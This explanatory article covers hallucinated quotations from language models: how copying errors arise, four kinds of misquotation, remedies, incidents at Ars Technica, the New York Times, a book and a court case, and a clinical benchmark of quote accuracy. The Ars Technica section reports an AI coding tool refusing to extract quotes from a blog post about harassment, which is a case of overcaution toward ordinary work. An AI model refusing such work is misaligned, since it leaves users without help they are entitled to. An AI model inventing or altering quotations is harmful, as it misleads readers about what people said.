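# Hallucinated quotations from language models, and how to restrict quotes to verbatim source text

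## What a hallucinated quotation is and how a model writes one

A hallucinated quotation is text that a language model presents as someone's exact words but that does not appear in the source the model names. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to summarise news, court rulings and medical research, tasks that involve quoting. A hallucination is any plausible falsehood in a model's output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. A hallucinated quotation is the first kind if the user supplied the source in the prompt, and the second kind otherwise.

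Readers expect more accuracy from a quotation than from an ordinary sentence. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* was a 1991 US Supreme Court libel case about a magazine's quotations from a psychoanalyst. According to the summary of the ruling in U.S. Reports, quotation marks generally indicate a word-for-word reproduction and add authority to a statement. A reader who trusts the marks has little reason to check the source.

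Consider a report on a drug trial that contains this sentence:

> we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate

It has one negative and one positive finding, and the words "the drug" occur in both. Those two features are enough to produce most kinds of quotation error.

### How a model produces the next word

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Real systems often split long words, but the trial sentence is easier to follow if each of its sixteen words is one token. The context is all the text the model can read while it writes: the prompt, any documents a user or program has added, and the model's output so far. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

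Suppose a user asks for the trial sentence word for word, and the model has written "we found no evidence that the drug". The probabilities for the next token might be 0.90 for "lowers", 0.07 for "reduces" and 0.02 for "raises" (invented figures), with the rest spread over other tokens. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it would produce "reduces" about 7% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, here "lowers". But if the model gave "reduces" 0.48 and "lowers" 0.46, temperature 0 would produce "reduces", the wrong word, every time.

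Small risks also add up over a long quote. If every token had an independent 99% chance of being right, the sixteen-word sentence would come out intact about 85% of the time and a hundred-word passage about 37% of the time. (Real errors are not independent; they cluster at particular points.)

### Copying as a learned tendency

Nothing in this cycle fetches text. A word processor's copy command reproduces characters exactly and can't substitute a synonym. A standard language model has no such command, so it has to learn during training to give a high probability to whatever token came next in the source. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) found that the ability to copy from context lags behind the model's general improvement, then rises abruptly. Models get plenty of practice, since about 60% of the tokens in one popular training corpus have already appeared earlier in the same stretch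 of roughly 4,000 tokens, according to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). Yet the same paper reports that ordinary Transformers, the network design behind most language models, fail a trivial copying task once the vocabulary is large enough. It proposes adding a component that points to an earlier position in the context.

Language models have two ways of repeating text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examines attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that look back at earlier tokens. Some heads find the place in the context that matches the current token and promote the single token that followed it. Others carry over the meaning of a whole word, which is useful for translation. Both groups work together when a model repeats meaningful text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and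 prompted it to copy a literary sentence. It wrote a fluent paraphrase that changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". The experiment doesn't measure how often an intact model makes such changes, but it shows how a near-miss quotation could arise, such as one that has "reduces" where the source has "lowers".

Intact models also make copying errors. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small open models reproduced passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings at temperature 0. On average, the models got about half of the outputs exactly right. At each step, the researchers compared the score of the correct source token with that of the highest-scoring alternative. Correctly copied tokens mostly scored well above the alternative, and errors occurred where the two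 scores were close. In one kind of error, drift, a plausible wrong token scores slightly higher than the right one in the middle of a passage. One model, for example, changed one capital P to lowercase in a random key. In the other kind, overrun, the requested passage has ended, but the source's next token scores slightly higher than any alternative, so the model keeps copying. A model asked only for the blood-pressure finding would overrun if it continued into "but the drug raises heart rate".

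Repetition makes copying harder. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2026, on strings that fit easily in their contexts. When they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then corrupting some of the symbols, accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed intact. They describe two ways a model could copy. It could track its position, fetching the eighth token when it needs the eighth, or it could match the last few tokens it wrote against the source and continue from there. Their evidence, partly from looking inside small models they trained, suggests that models mix the two methods unreliably.

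The trial sentence has the same problem on a small scale. After "the drug", the source continues once with "lowers" and once with "raises", so a model has to match the longer phrase "that the drug" to determine which comes next. A model that matched only "the drug" could jump from the first finding to the second and write "we found no evidence that the drug raises heart rate".

I would not read too much into the failure rates on such strings, which the experimenters chose for their repetitiveness.

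Ordinary prose repeats itself far less, and current models usually quote accurately when given clear instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical guidelines, and most of them attached verbatim quotes to over 90% of their claims. Models have a strong tendency to copy the source text, but nothing guarantees that they will.

### Quoting from memory and quoting from a document

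The copying experiments above all put the source in the context, but often it is not there. A model can quote from memory or from a document. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, calls attribution "parametric" when it relies on what the model's parameters retain from training, and "non-parametric" when it relies on external evidence that someone supplies. The survey counts 25 parametric approaches and 126 non-parametric ones.

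A model quoting from memory has no source text to match. It may have retained the wording of a famous speech that appears in thousands of training documents, but little more than the gist of an obscure interview. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. They don't analyze quotations, but the wording of a little-read article seems similarly arbitrary, because nothing about a drug determines whether researchers wrote "lowers" or "reduces". Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests encourage guessing, since they award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". By that reasoning, a model tuned to such tests will tend to supply a quotation instead of indicating that it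 lacks the wording.

When the source document is in the context, the model can copy quotations from it, and ordinary software can compare them with the original. If the prompt contains only a web address, the model still writes from memory unless a tool fetches the page and adds its text to the context. The output may look the same in either case.

### Four ways a quotation fails

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union catalogued such errors in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The toolkit draws on a study in which 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. Under its standard, a direct quote must use the source's exact words in the same order.

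Some quotations consist of invented words. For example, Google's Gemini cited a source for a quotation describing the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the source did not contain that phrase. A model would make the same error if it quoted the trial report as saying "patients tolerated the drug well" when those words were not in the report.

Altered words are harder to spot, because the speaker did say something similar. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, on a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." The broadcaster's evaluator thought the error probably came from news outlets that had reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. Some alterations keep the meaning, such as changing "lowers" to "reduces" in the trial sentence, but deleting "no" reverses the finding.

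A model can also attribute real words to the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, Ukraine's economy minister at the time, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, even though the article it cited had the right name. A program that checked only whether the words appeared in the article would accept the quote.

The remaining type of failure joins real fragments into a sentence nobody wrote, such as "we found no evidence that the drug raises heart rate". The toolkit has no separate heading for these splices and would presumably count them as altered quotes. They deserve their own category because a careless check can miss them. Any three consecutive words in that splice also appear together in the trial sentence, but the researchers reported the opposite about heart rate.

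### What to ask of a quote

A strictly verbatim quotation matches its source character for character, but many checkers accept less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues count three kinds of match: exact; normalized, which ignores differences in capitals, symbols and formatting; and elided, which allows an ellipsis in the middle. The looser tests accept harmless variations but also some harmful ones. For example, a checker that required only matching pieces in the right order would accept "we found no evidence that ... the drug raises heart rate", even if the ellipsis joined two separate claims.

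Is it from the named source? This takes in the document and the speaker, since one article may quote several people.

Is its meaning preserved? Here the trial sentence gives its most awkward result. The words "the drug lowers blood pressure" stand in it, unbroken and in order, as words six to ten. As a quotation they pass the strictest test of wording, and they turn a failure to find an effect into a report of that effect. Wording and meaning can come apart in either direction:

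| Quotation | Verbatim and unbroken? | Meaning preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug raises heart rate" | Yes | Yes |
| "the drug lowers blood pressure" | Yes | No |
| "we found no evidence that the drug reduces blood pressure" | No | Yes |
| "we found no evidence that the drug raises heart rate" | No | No |

Libel law makes a similar distinction. According to the summary of *Masson* reproduced on Justia, a legal information site, deliberately altering someone's words counts as knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. An altered quote that creates no legal liability under this rule is still a misquotation.

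A quote can be accurate and fair and still not be enough to support the claim, so support needs a separate check. For example, "The drug raises heart rate" does not establish that the drug raises heart rate by ten beats a minute in older patients. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of legal filings with AI errors, lists three kinds of problem for the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT: ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotes and seven of misrepresented case law. Correcting the false quotation would have left the other seventeen problems in place.

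### Three kinds of remedy

Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero while the model writes. In pointer quoting, the model identifies a passage, for example by its number, and ordinary software inserts the text. Checking afterwards means letting the model write freely, then searching the source for each quotation.

Constraining the output to source text, searching the source for the quotation, and pointer quoting all deal with the quotation's wording. If the source contains "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure", the constraint would still let the model quote only "the drug lowers blood pressure", and a search would find those words in the source. Pointer quoting would prevent this if the software could insert only whole sentences.

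## The Ars Technica retraction and other published misquotations

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it attributed sentences to a man who had never said or written them. The reporter had been trying to collect verbatim quotes, and he gave an unusually detailed account of how he failed. The New York Times, a book author and a California lawyer have also published false quotations generated by AI tools, but it is harder to tell what text the tools had access to in those cases.

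### A paraphrase in the notes

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks online with little supervision. A blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name, and Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog.

Ars Technica ran its story on Friday, 13 February, under the bylines of Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints the statement in which Edwards later explained the error. He was ill with COVID and working from bed, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from Thursday. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding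 agent. The tool refused to process the post, which Edwards attributed to content restrictions because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange, he wrote, he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". The paraphrase ended up in his outline notes as a quotation, and he moved it into the draft without checking it against the blog.

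At least two false quotations reached readers. One was a prediction that people will find it harder to trace "the boundary between human intent and machine output". 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that it does not appear in Shambaugh's blog. The other, which Shambaugh reprinted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, was a warning that inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record". Both are smooth, general statements of the kind found in a summary.

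Shambaugh objected publicly, and Ars Technica took the article down. 404 Media dates the removal to the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates it two days later. Friday seems right, because a reader's comment on Shambaugh's blog reproduces a notice from that afternoon in which an Ars Technica staff member said the site had pulled the story. On Sunday, in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher blamed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". He wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases, and that the site forbids AI-generated material unless the article labels it and presents it as a demonstration.

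Edwards took full responsibility and wrote that Orland had no part in the error. On 27 February the site's creative director closed the readers' comment thread with a message saying the review was complete and Ars Technica had taken "the appropriate internal steps". By the next day Edwards's staff page described his job in the past tense. Dupré then reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed him.

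### Was the blog post in the model's context?

Shambaugh and Edwards give different accounts. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar to fetch quotes, and that the model had made them up when it couldn't open the page. If Edwards instead pasted the post into ChatGPT himself, the model had the correct wording in its context. Edwards's version deserves more weight because he was describing his own actions.

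Edwards didn't say whether he pasted all or only part of the post, and it is unclear who added the quotation marks. A chatbot asked to summarize the trial report from the previous section could fairly say that the researchers could not show a benefit for blood pressure. That summary becomes a misquotation only if someone puts it in quotation marks and attributes it to the researchers. Fisher's phrase suggests that ChatGPT presented its text as a quotation, but Edwards's "paraphrased version" is also consistent with an ordinary summary that he later mistook for Shambaugh's words. If so, the model did not hallucinate a quotation in the strict sense, and the error arose in the reporter's notes.

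The type of failure is uncertain for the same reason. A paraphrase counts as altered words, but neither published example looks like a sentence with a word or two changed. If Shambaugh's guess were right, both would be inventions.

Checking the quotations against the original post afterwards would have caught both under either account. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long, and a search of it for either sentence would have found nothing. A copy constraint or pointer quoting in the extraction tool would not have helped, because that tool returned no quotes and the false ones came from the chatbot Edwards used next. A safeguard in one program does not cover text that reaches the article another way, which is a reason to check the finished draft even when the tools are good.

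### A politician's views, rendered as a speech

The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April 2026 its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article attributed the remark to a March speech, and the newspaper also printed the remark on page A7.

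Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* credits the discovery to a reader, who apparently raised the problem on Bluesky the day after publication. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the paper said that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

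That wording establishes that the tool itself presented the summary as a quotation, which remains uncertain in the Ars Technica case, but not whether the tool had a transcript of any speech in its context. The corrected article quotes a speech from April instead of the March one, which makes it even harder to tell what the tool was summarising. Pugliese wrote in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* that the Times had given no further public update on the incident, even as it reminded its freelancers of its AI policy.

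As far as the note shows, the quoted words were invented. Even if they summarized the party leader's views accurately, "turncoats" is an insult, and readers of political news want to know whether the leader used it. A quote can broadly match someone's opinions and still misreport what they said.

The article named a particular speech, so a search of the transcript would probably have exposed the quotation, but someone would first have had to find the transcript. The other two remedies, a copy constraint and pointer quoting, also work only if someone has given the system the source document.

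### Twenty-six quotes in an edited book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week the Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. One, attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, began "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror". FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) excerpts the report, in which Swisher says she "never said that".

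In his first statement, quoted in the Miami Herald's copy of the Times report, Rosenbaum conceded "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". In October, he put the number of quotes that did not hold up at 26 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). The book had over 400 citations and had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

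Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He recalls that the early errors were easy to spot: dead links, false identification numbers for academic papers, and quotes with no source. The editors had a harder time with errors that read well. He also writes that AI "fixed" some of the quotes during editing.

If he is right about the "fixed" quotes, a quotation could have been accurate when Rosenbaum first typed it and wrong by the time the book went to press. An editor who checked it early would have been right to approve it. Polishing prose conflicts with preserving quotations. For example, anyone asked to tighten the trial sentence would be tempted to replace its second "the drug" with "it", which is a reasonable edit to an author's own prose but makes a quotation inexact.

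For quotes that went wrong this way, the right wording was presumably in the model's context as part of the manuscript, whether or not the original source was there too. For quotes that the tools supplied during research, it is unknown whether the right wording was in context. The Swisher quotation looks like an invention, given her denial. Rosenbaum's phrase "improperly attributed" suggests that other quotes were real words credited to the wrong person, and the "fixed" ones would be altered words. Some quotes may also have been splices. MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026) relays a remark by Fuller, whom Rosenbaum interviewed, about AI "mixing and matching quotations". The remark is too general to show that any of the 26 was a splice, and it is unclear how the 26 divide among the four types.

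Checking the quotes after the last AI edit would have worked for any with an accessible source. Pointer quoting could have prevented the "fixes" if software had inserted the passages only after that edit, because the editing model would have had no quoted wording to improve. Both methods need a source text to compare against. The first quotation the Times asked Rosenbaum about was from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neither software nor an editor could verify it without a recording, notes or a published source.

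### Invented passages from real judgments

Misquotations are easier to confirm in court filings, because judges can look up the sources. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an otherwise routine appeal in an employment dispute, the California Court of Appeal found that the plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had fabricated quotations in both of his briefs. The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabrications, and that his reply brief contained many more.

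Most of the cases were real. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin*, a 2011 decision, on when a party may ask a second time for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment, and the judges knew of no other case that contained the passage. The brief also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to a 1989 decision that contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". Invented quotations like these are harder to notice than invented cases, because a reader who looks up the citation finds a real judgment and has to read it to discover that the words are missing.

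Mostafavi told the court that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Mixon, the court's managing attorney, names the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, and concludes that AI cannot verify AI.

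That conclusion may be too broad. It is unclear whether any of the four models had the judgments in its context. If they had only the brief, ChatGPT was quoting from memory, and the other three could judge only whether the passages sounded like something a court would write, which they did. A model that could read *Schimmel* would have had a much easier task, and an ordinary text search of the judgment would have shown that the quotation was false.

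The Schimmel quotation also supported an argument that had little real authority behind it. Mostafavi contended that the trial court had no discretion to consider the second motion, and the appeal judges held that a California Supreme Court decision directly contradicted him. They cited another court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when few or no real authorities meet the user's request. Mostafavi's brief fits that observation well, but a single brief can't establish the pattern.

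Searching a legal database for each quotation would have caught the invented ones. Pointer quoting or a copy constraint could have prevented them if the system had first retrieved the judgments. Neither remedy would have caught the places where the brief cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, its argument about repeated motions relied on a real decision that does not discuss them.

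The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000, give his client a copy of the opinion and certify that he had done so. It also sent a copy to the State Bar. It did not order him to pay the other side's attorney's fees as a sanction, partly because the opposing lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications. Those lawyers seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself.

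### Why these cases don't give a rate

People outside the writing and editing exposed all four sets of false quotations: the man whom Ars Technica misquoted, a reader of the Times, a reporter investigating Rosenbaum's book, and the judges in *Noland*. The quotations were fairly easy to expose because they were attributed to well-known people, a blogger following the coverage, or public judgments. A false quotation from an obscure technical report could stay in print for years. Known incidents therefore probably overrepresent errors that somebody had the means and motive to find.

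Lists of incidents have the same limitation. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running record of AI mishaps in the press published by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the Poilievre quote alongside fake authors and AI-written columns. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, Willison notes that Charlotin's database of legal filings with AI errors grew from 116 cases in late May 2025 to 168 in early July. Models may have been getting worse, but it is at least as likely that more lawyers were using them, judges had begun to look for false citations, or people were reporting more of the cases they found. Neither list counts the quotations that AI tools reproduced correctly, so neither can be used to calculate what share are wrong. Measuring that share requires choosing quotations without regard to whether they contain errors and checking each one against its source.

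## A clinical test of how often current models quote accurately

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues checked every quote that fourteen language models attached to their answers to medical questions. Most of the models copied almost perfectly, but their quotes often didn't support everything in the sentences they accompanied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

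### The questions and the citation format

The models answered questions using four clinical guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, which cover high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. The researchers sampled 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write three questions about each, for a total of 222. One asked for a fact, another described a patient, and the third asked how to discuss the subject with a patient. For example, one question asked the model to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes whose reading was 145/90.

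For each question, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the relevant guideline sections by reading short summaries. It did this once, and all fourteen models then read the same selection, so their own search ability didn't affect their results.

The prompt asked for two or three short sentences of plain prose. After each claim, the model had to add a marker in double curly braces containing the identifier of a guideline section, a vertical bar, and a short verbatim quote from that section. Each sentence had to make sense without the marker. In a finished product, a small numbered link that opens the quote would replace each marker. The format also makes the quotes easy to check, because software can extract each one and search for it in the section the model named.

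For the drug trial, a model might write that the researchers found a rise in heart rate but no evidence of lower blood pressure, then add a marker containing "the drug raises heart rate".

### What counted as verbatim

A quote could pass under the exact, normalized or elided matching rule from the first section. The normalized rule ignores capitalization, extra spaces, and the differences between curly and straight quotation marks or kinds of dash. It also removes the guideline's reference numbers, list bullets and table markup. Under this rule, "The drug raises heart rate" would match the trial sentence despite its capital T, but "the drug reduces blood pressure" would not.

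Under the elided rule, software checks that the pieces of a quote separated by ellipses appear in the cited section in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain. This rule would accept splices like the one in the first section. It would also accept "the drug lowers blood pressure ... in men ... the drug raises heart rate", even though the source doesn't mention men, because "in men" is only six characters long.

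These loopholes barely affect the results for the stronger models. Elided quotes made up at most 0.1% of citations for ten of the fourteen models, though they reached 7.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. Of Opus 5's 1,065 citations, 99.5% matched exactly and the rest matched after normalization. For GPT-5.4, 94.3% matched exactly and another 3.1% matched after normalization.

Before the test, GPT-4o transcribed the guidelines' figures and tables into plain text. The test therefore checked quotes from tables against that transcription rather than the published guideline. If the transcription contained a wrong dose, a model could copy it and pass.

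### From sentence to supported claim

Zhang and colleagues put each claim through a series of checks they call a claim funnel. First, software removes the markers and splits the answer into sentences, and DeepSeek V4 Flash picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. The number of these claims is the denominator for every rate that follows.

The next check, coverage, is whether the claim has a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it. Software then applies the matching rules and discards any quote that fails. A claim passes this stage if at least one of its quotes remains.

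Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash takes the question, the claim and the remaining quotes, and classifies the quotes as supporting all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or as contradicting it. The trial answer above would reach this step with its one quote and be rated partially supported, because "the drug raises heart rate" leaves out the finding on blood pressure. Adding the quote "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure" would make it fully supported.

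The percentages below are all shares of the model's claims, so each row shows where a model loses them.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
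| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The scores of the top six models in the table barely drop until the last column. If the test had stopped at verbatim matching, Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 would have looked equally good.

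Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, did have trouble copying quotes. Only 69.0% of its 783 citations passed the verbatim check, and more than a third of those that passed needed normalization. The researchers don't divide the roughly 240 failures into altered and invented quotes, so it is unclear how many would have misled a reader. Haiku 4.5 has so few claims in the table because it also wrote summary sentences without citations and often worked quoted evidence into its prose, which left fragments once the software had removed the markers.

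GPT-4.1 mini's coverage was low partly because it tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, where only the last claim got credit for them. When the researchers let a citation count for up to five preceding claims, its coverage rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. Even then, only 63.2% of its claims had a quote that passed the verbatim check.

### Why accurate quotes fell short

Most of the shortfall came from what the researchers call unsupported additions, details in the claim that the quote doesn't mention. In one answer, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote mentioned the aspirin, the dose and the preeclampsia, but not the twelfth week, so a clinician would still have had to open the guideline to confirm the timing.

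Of the 401 Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quote but were not fully supported, 347 added information. Another 40 were stronger than the quote. For example, a model might write "the drug does not lower blood pressure" and cite "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure". The remaining 14 applied a recommendation to too many people or turned an association into a cause.

Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences make more points and need more evidence. Among claims with a verbatim quote, 52% of Opus 5's ran to 35 words or more, against 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 also did worse on claims of similar length. Its quotes fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words and 28.1% of those with at least 35, compared with 81.0% and 72.1% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had matched GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long claims but kept its own success rate at each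 length, its share of fully supported claims would have risen only from 37.8% to about 44.5%, so sentence length explains about a sixth of the gap between the two models. (These shares exclude claims with no verbatim quote. With those included, Opus 5's actual share is 37.1%.)

Opus 5 quoted slightly more text for each of these claims than GPT-5.4 did. It attached an average of 1.62 passing quotes per claim, with a mean length of 176 characters, while GPT-5.4 attached 1.74 with a mean length of 150. The difference between the models' results seems to lie mainly in which passages they chose.

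The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a "SHORT" passage and did not say that the quote had to cover the whole claim. The researchers reran all fourteen models with one instruction changed to require that the quote support every point in the claim. The fully supported share rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotes across all the models became about 27% longer. Rates of verbatim copying hardly changed for most models. The change is easy and worth making for anyone building such a system, but Opus 5 remained almost as far behind GPT-5.4 as before.

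### Recovering the missing evidence

A claim that goes beyond its quote may be invented, or the evidence may be elsewhere in the text the model read. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took the partly supported claims that contained an unsupported addition. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each claim and every guideline section the answering model had seen, and asked it to copy out supporting passages. Software then ran the same verbatim check on those passages.

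The search recovered 316 of Opus 5's 345 eligible claims. With the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 out of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4 rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. So most of the additions came from the guidelines, but the models had not quoted the relevant lines. Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6%, because many of its claims had no verbatim quote and were therefore not eligible for the search.

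The 85.1% figure measures what the sources could support. Readers of Opus 5's original answers would still see full support for only 37.1% of the claims. A product could run the same search before showing the answer, but it would rely on the searching model's judgment that the new passages are sufficient, because the software confirms only that they appear in the guideline.

### Synthetic questions and a model as judge

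The test was fairly easy because GPT-4o mini wrote each question from a particular subsection of the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer. Real clinicians also ask about things the guidelines don't cover, and models are probably most likely to stretch or invent a quote in those cases. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions produced with the same prompts. One approved all of them, and the other approved 130 and suggested rewording the other five.

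The support figures depend on the judgment of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the fourteen models tested. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of its cases by hand without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of cases respectively. They agreed with each other on 91.4%, about as often as they agreed with the model.

However, the grader tended to underrate full support. The two researchers never downgraded a claim it had called fully supported, but of the 30 it had called partly supported, one researcher considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If that pattern held across all of Opus 5's answers, the model's score would rise from 37.1% to roughly 45% to 47%. This correction is rough because the sample was small and mixed different models, and it would raise other models' scores too.

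Scores vary with the judge, but Opus 5 stays far below GPT-5.4. Counting only claims with a verbatim quote, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% of Opus 5's claims and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. GPT-5 mini gave 38.9% and 76.3%, and the stricter Grok 4.3 gave 29.6% and 64.1%. Repeating the whole experiment changed the scores by about as much as changing the judge. In two further runs, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the published 37.1% is the lowest of its three results. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. Differences of a few points are therefore too small to rank models by, but the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is much larger.

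A bigger problem for detecting misquotation is that the judge never sees the text around a quote. If a model claimed that the drug had a benefit for blood pressure and quoted only "the drug lowers blood pressure" from the trial sentence, the claim would pass every stage of the funnel. The study tested whether a reader could verify a claim from the quote alone, and a reader who saw only those five words would also be misled. Its results therefore don't show how often models cut quotes in ways that change their meaning.

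The study also can't isolate the effect of reasoning before answering, because every model except GPT-4.1 mini ran with reasoning switched on. The next section covers that effect.

### The same model without an instruction to copy exactly

GPT-5.4 did far worse in a different study. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) tested whether models could turn interviews into draft education plans for children with disabilities. The model had to list the parent's concerns, each with a quotation in the parent's own words. Only 15 of GPT-5.4's 32 quotations (46.9%) appeared in the transcript. To check each quotation, software put equivalent Unicode characters into a standard form, removed all spaces, and searched the transcript for the quotation.

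Four of the 17 failures differed from the transcript only in punctuation, and ignoring those differences raises the figure to 59.4%. The other 13 had different wording. The instruction asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not require exact copying, so GPT-5.4 may have tidied up what the parent said. Interview transcripts contain plenty to tidy, since people repeat and correct themselves as they talk.

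Other models quoted verbatim more often when given the same instruction. DeepSeek V3.2 did so 95.0% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 94.4%, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 40.6%. An explicit demand for exact wording is evidently not necessary for every model, but leaving it out is risky.

The difference between GPT-5.4's 46.9% and the 97.4% of its citations that passed in the clinical test may not be due only to the instruction, because the language, the kind of source and the purpose of the quotes also changed. The clinical test used guidelines, which are edited English prose, while the 46.9% comes from conversations in Traditional Chinese. That test set had only ten transcripts, all written by GPT-5.4 and not recorded from real parents. With 32 quotations, the margin of error runs from about 31% to 64%, even if each quotation counts as an independent trial. Measuring the instruction's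 effect would require running the same transcripts with and without it.

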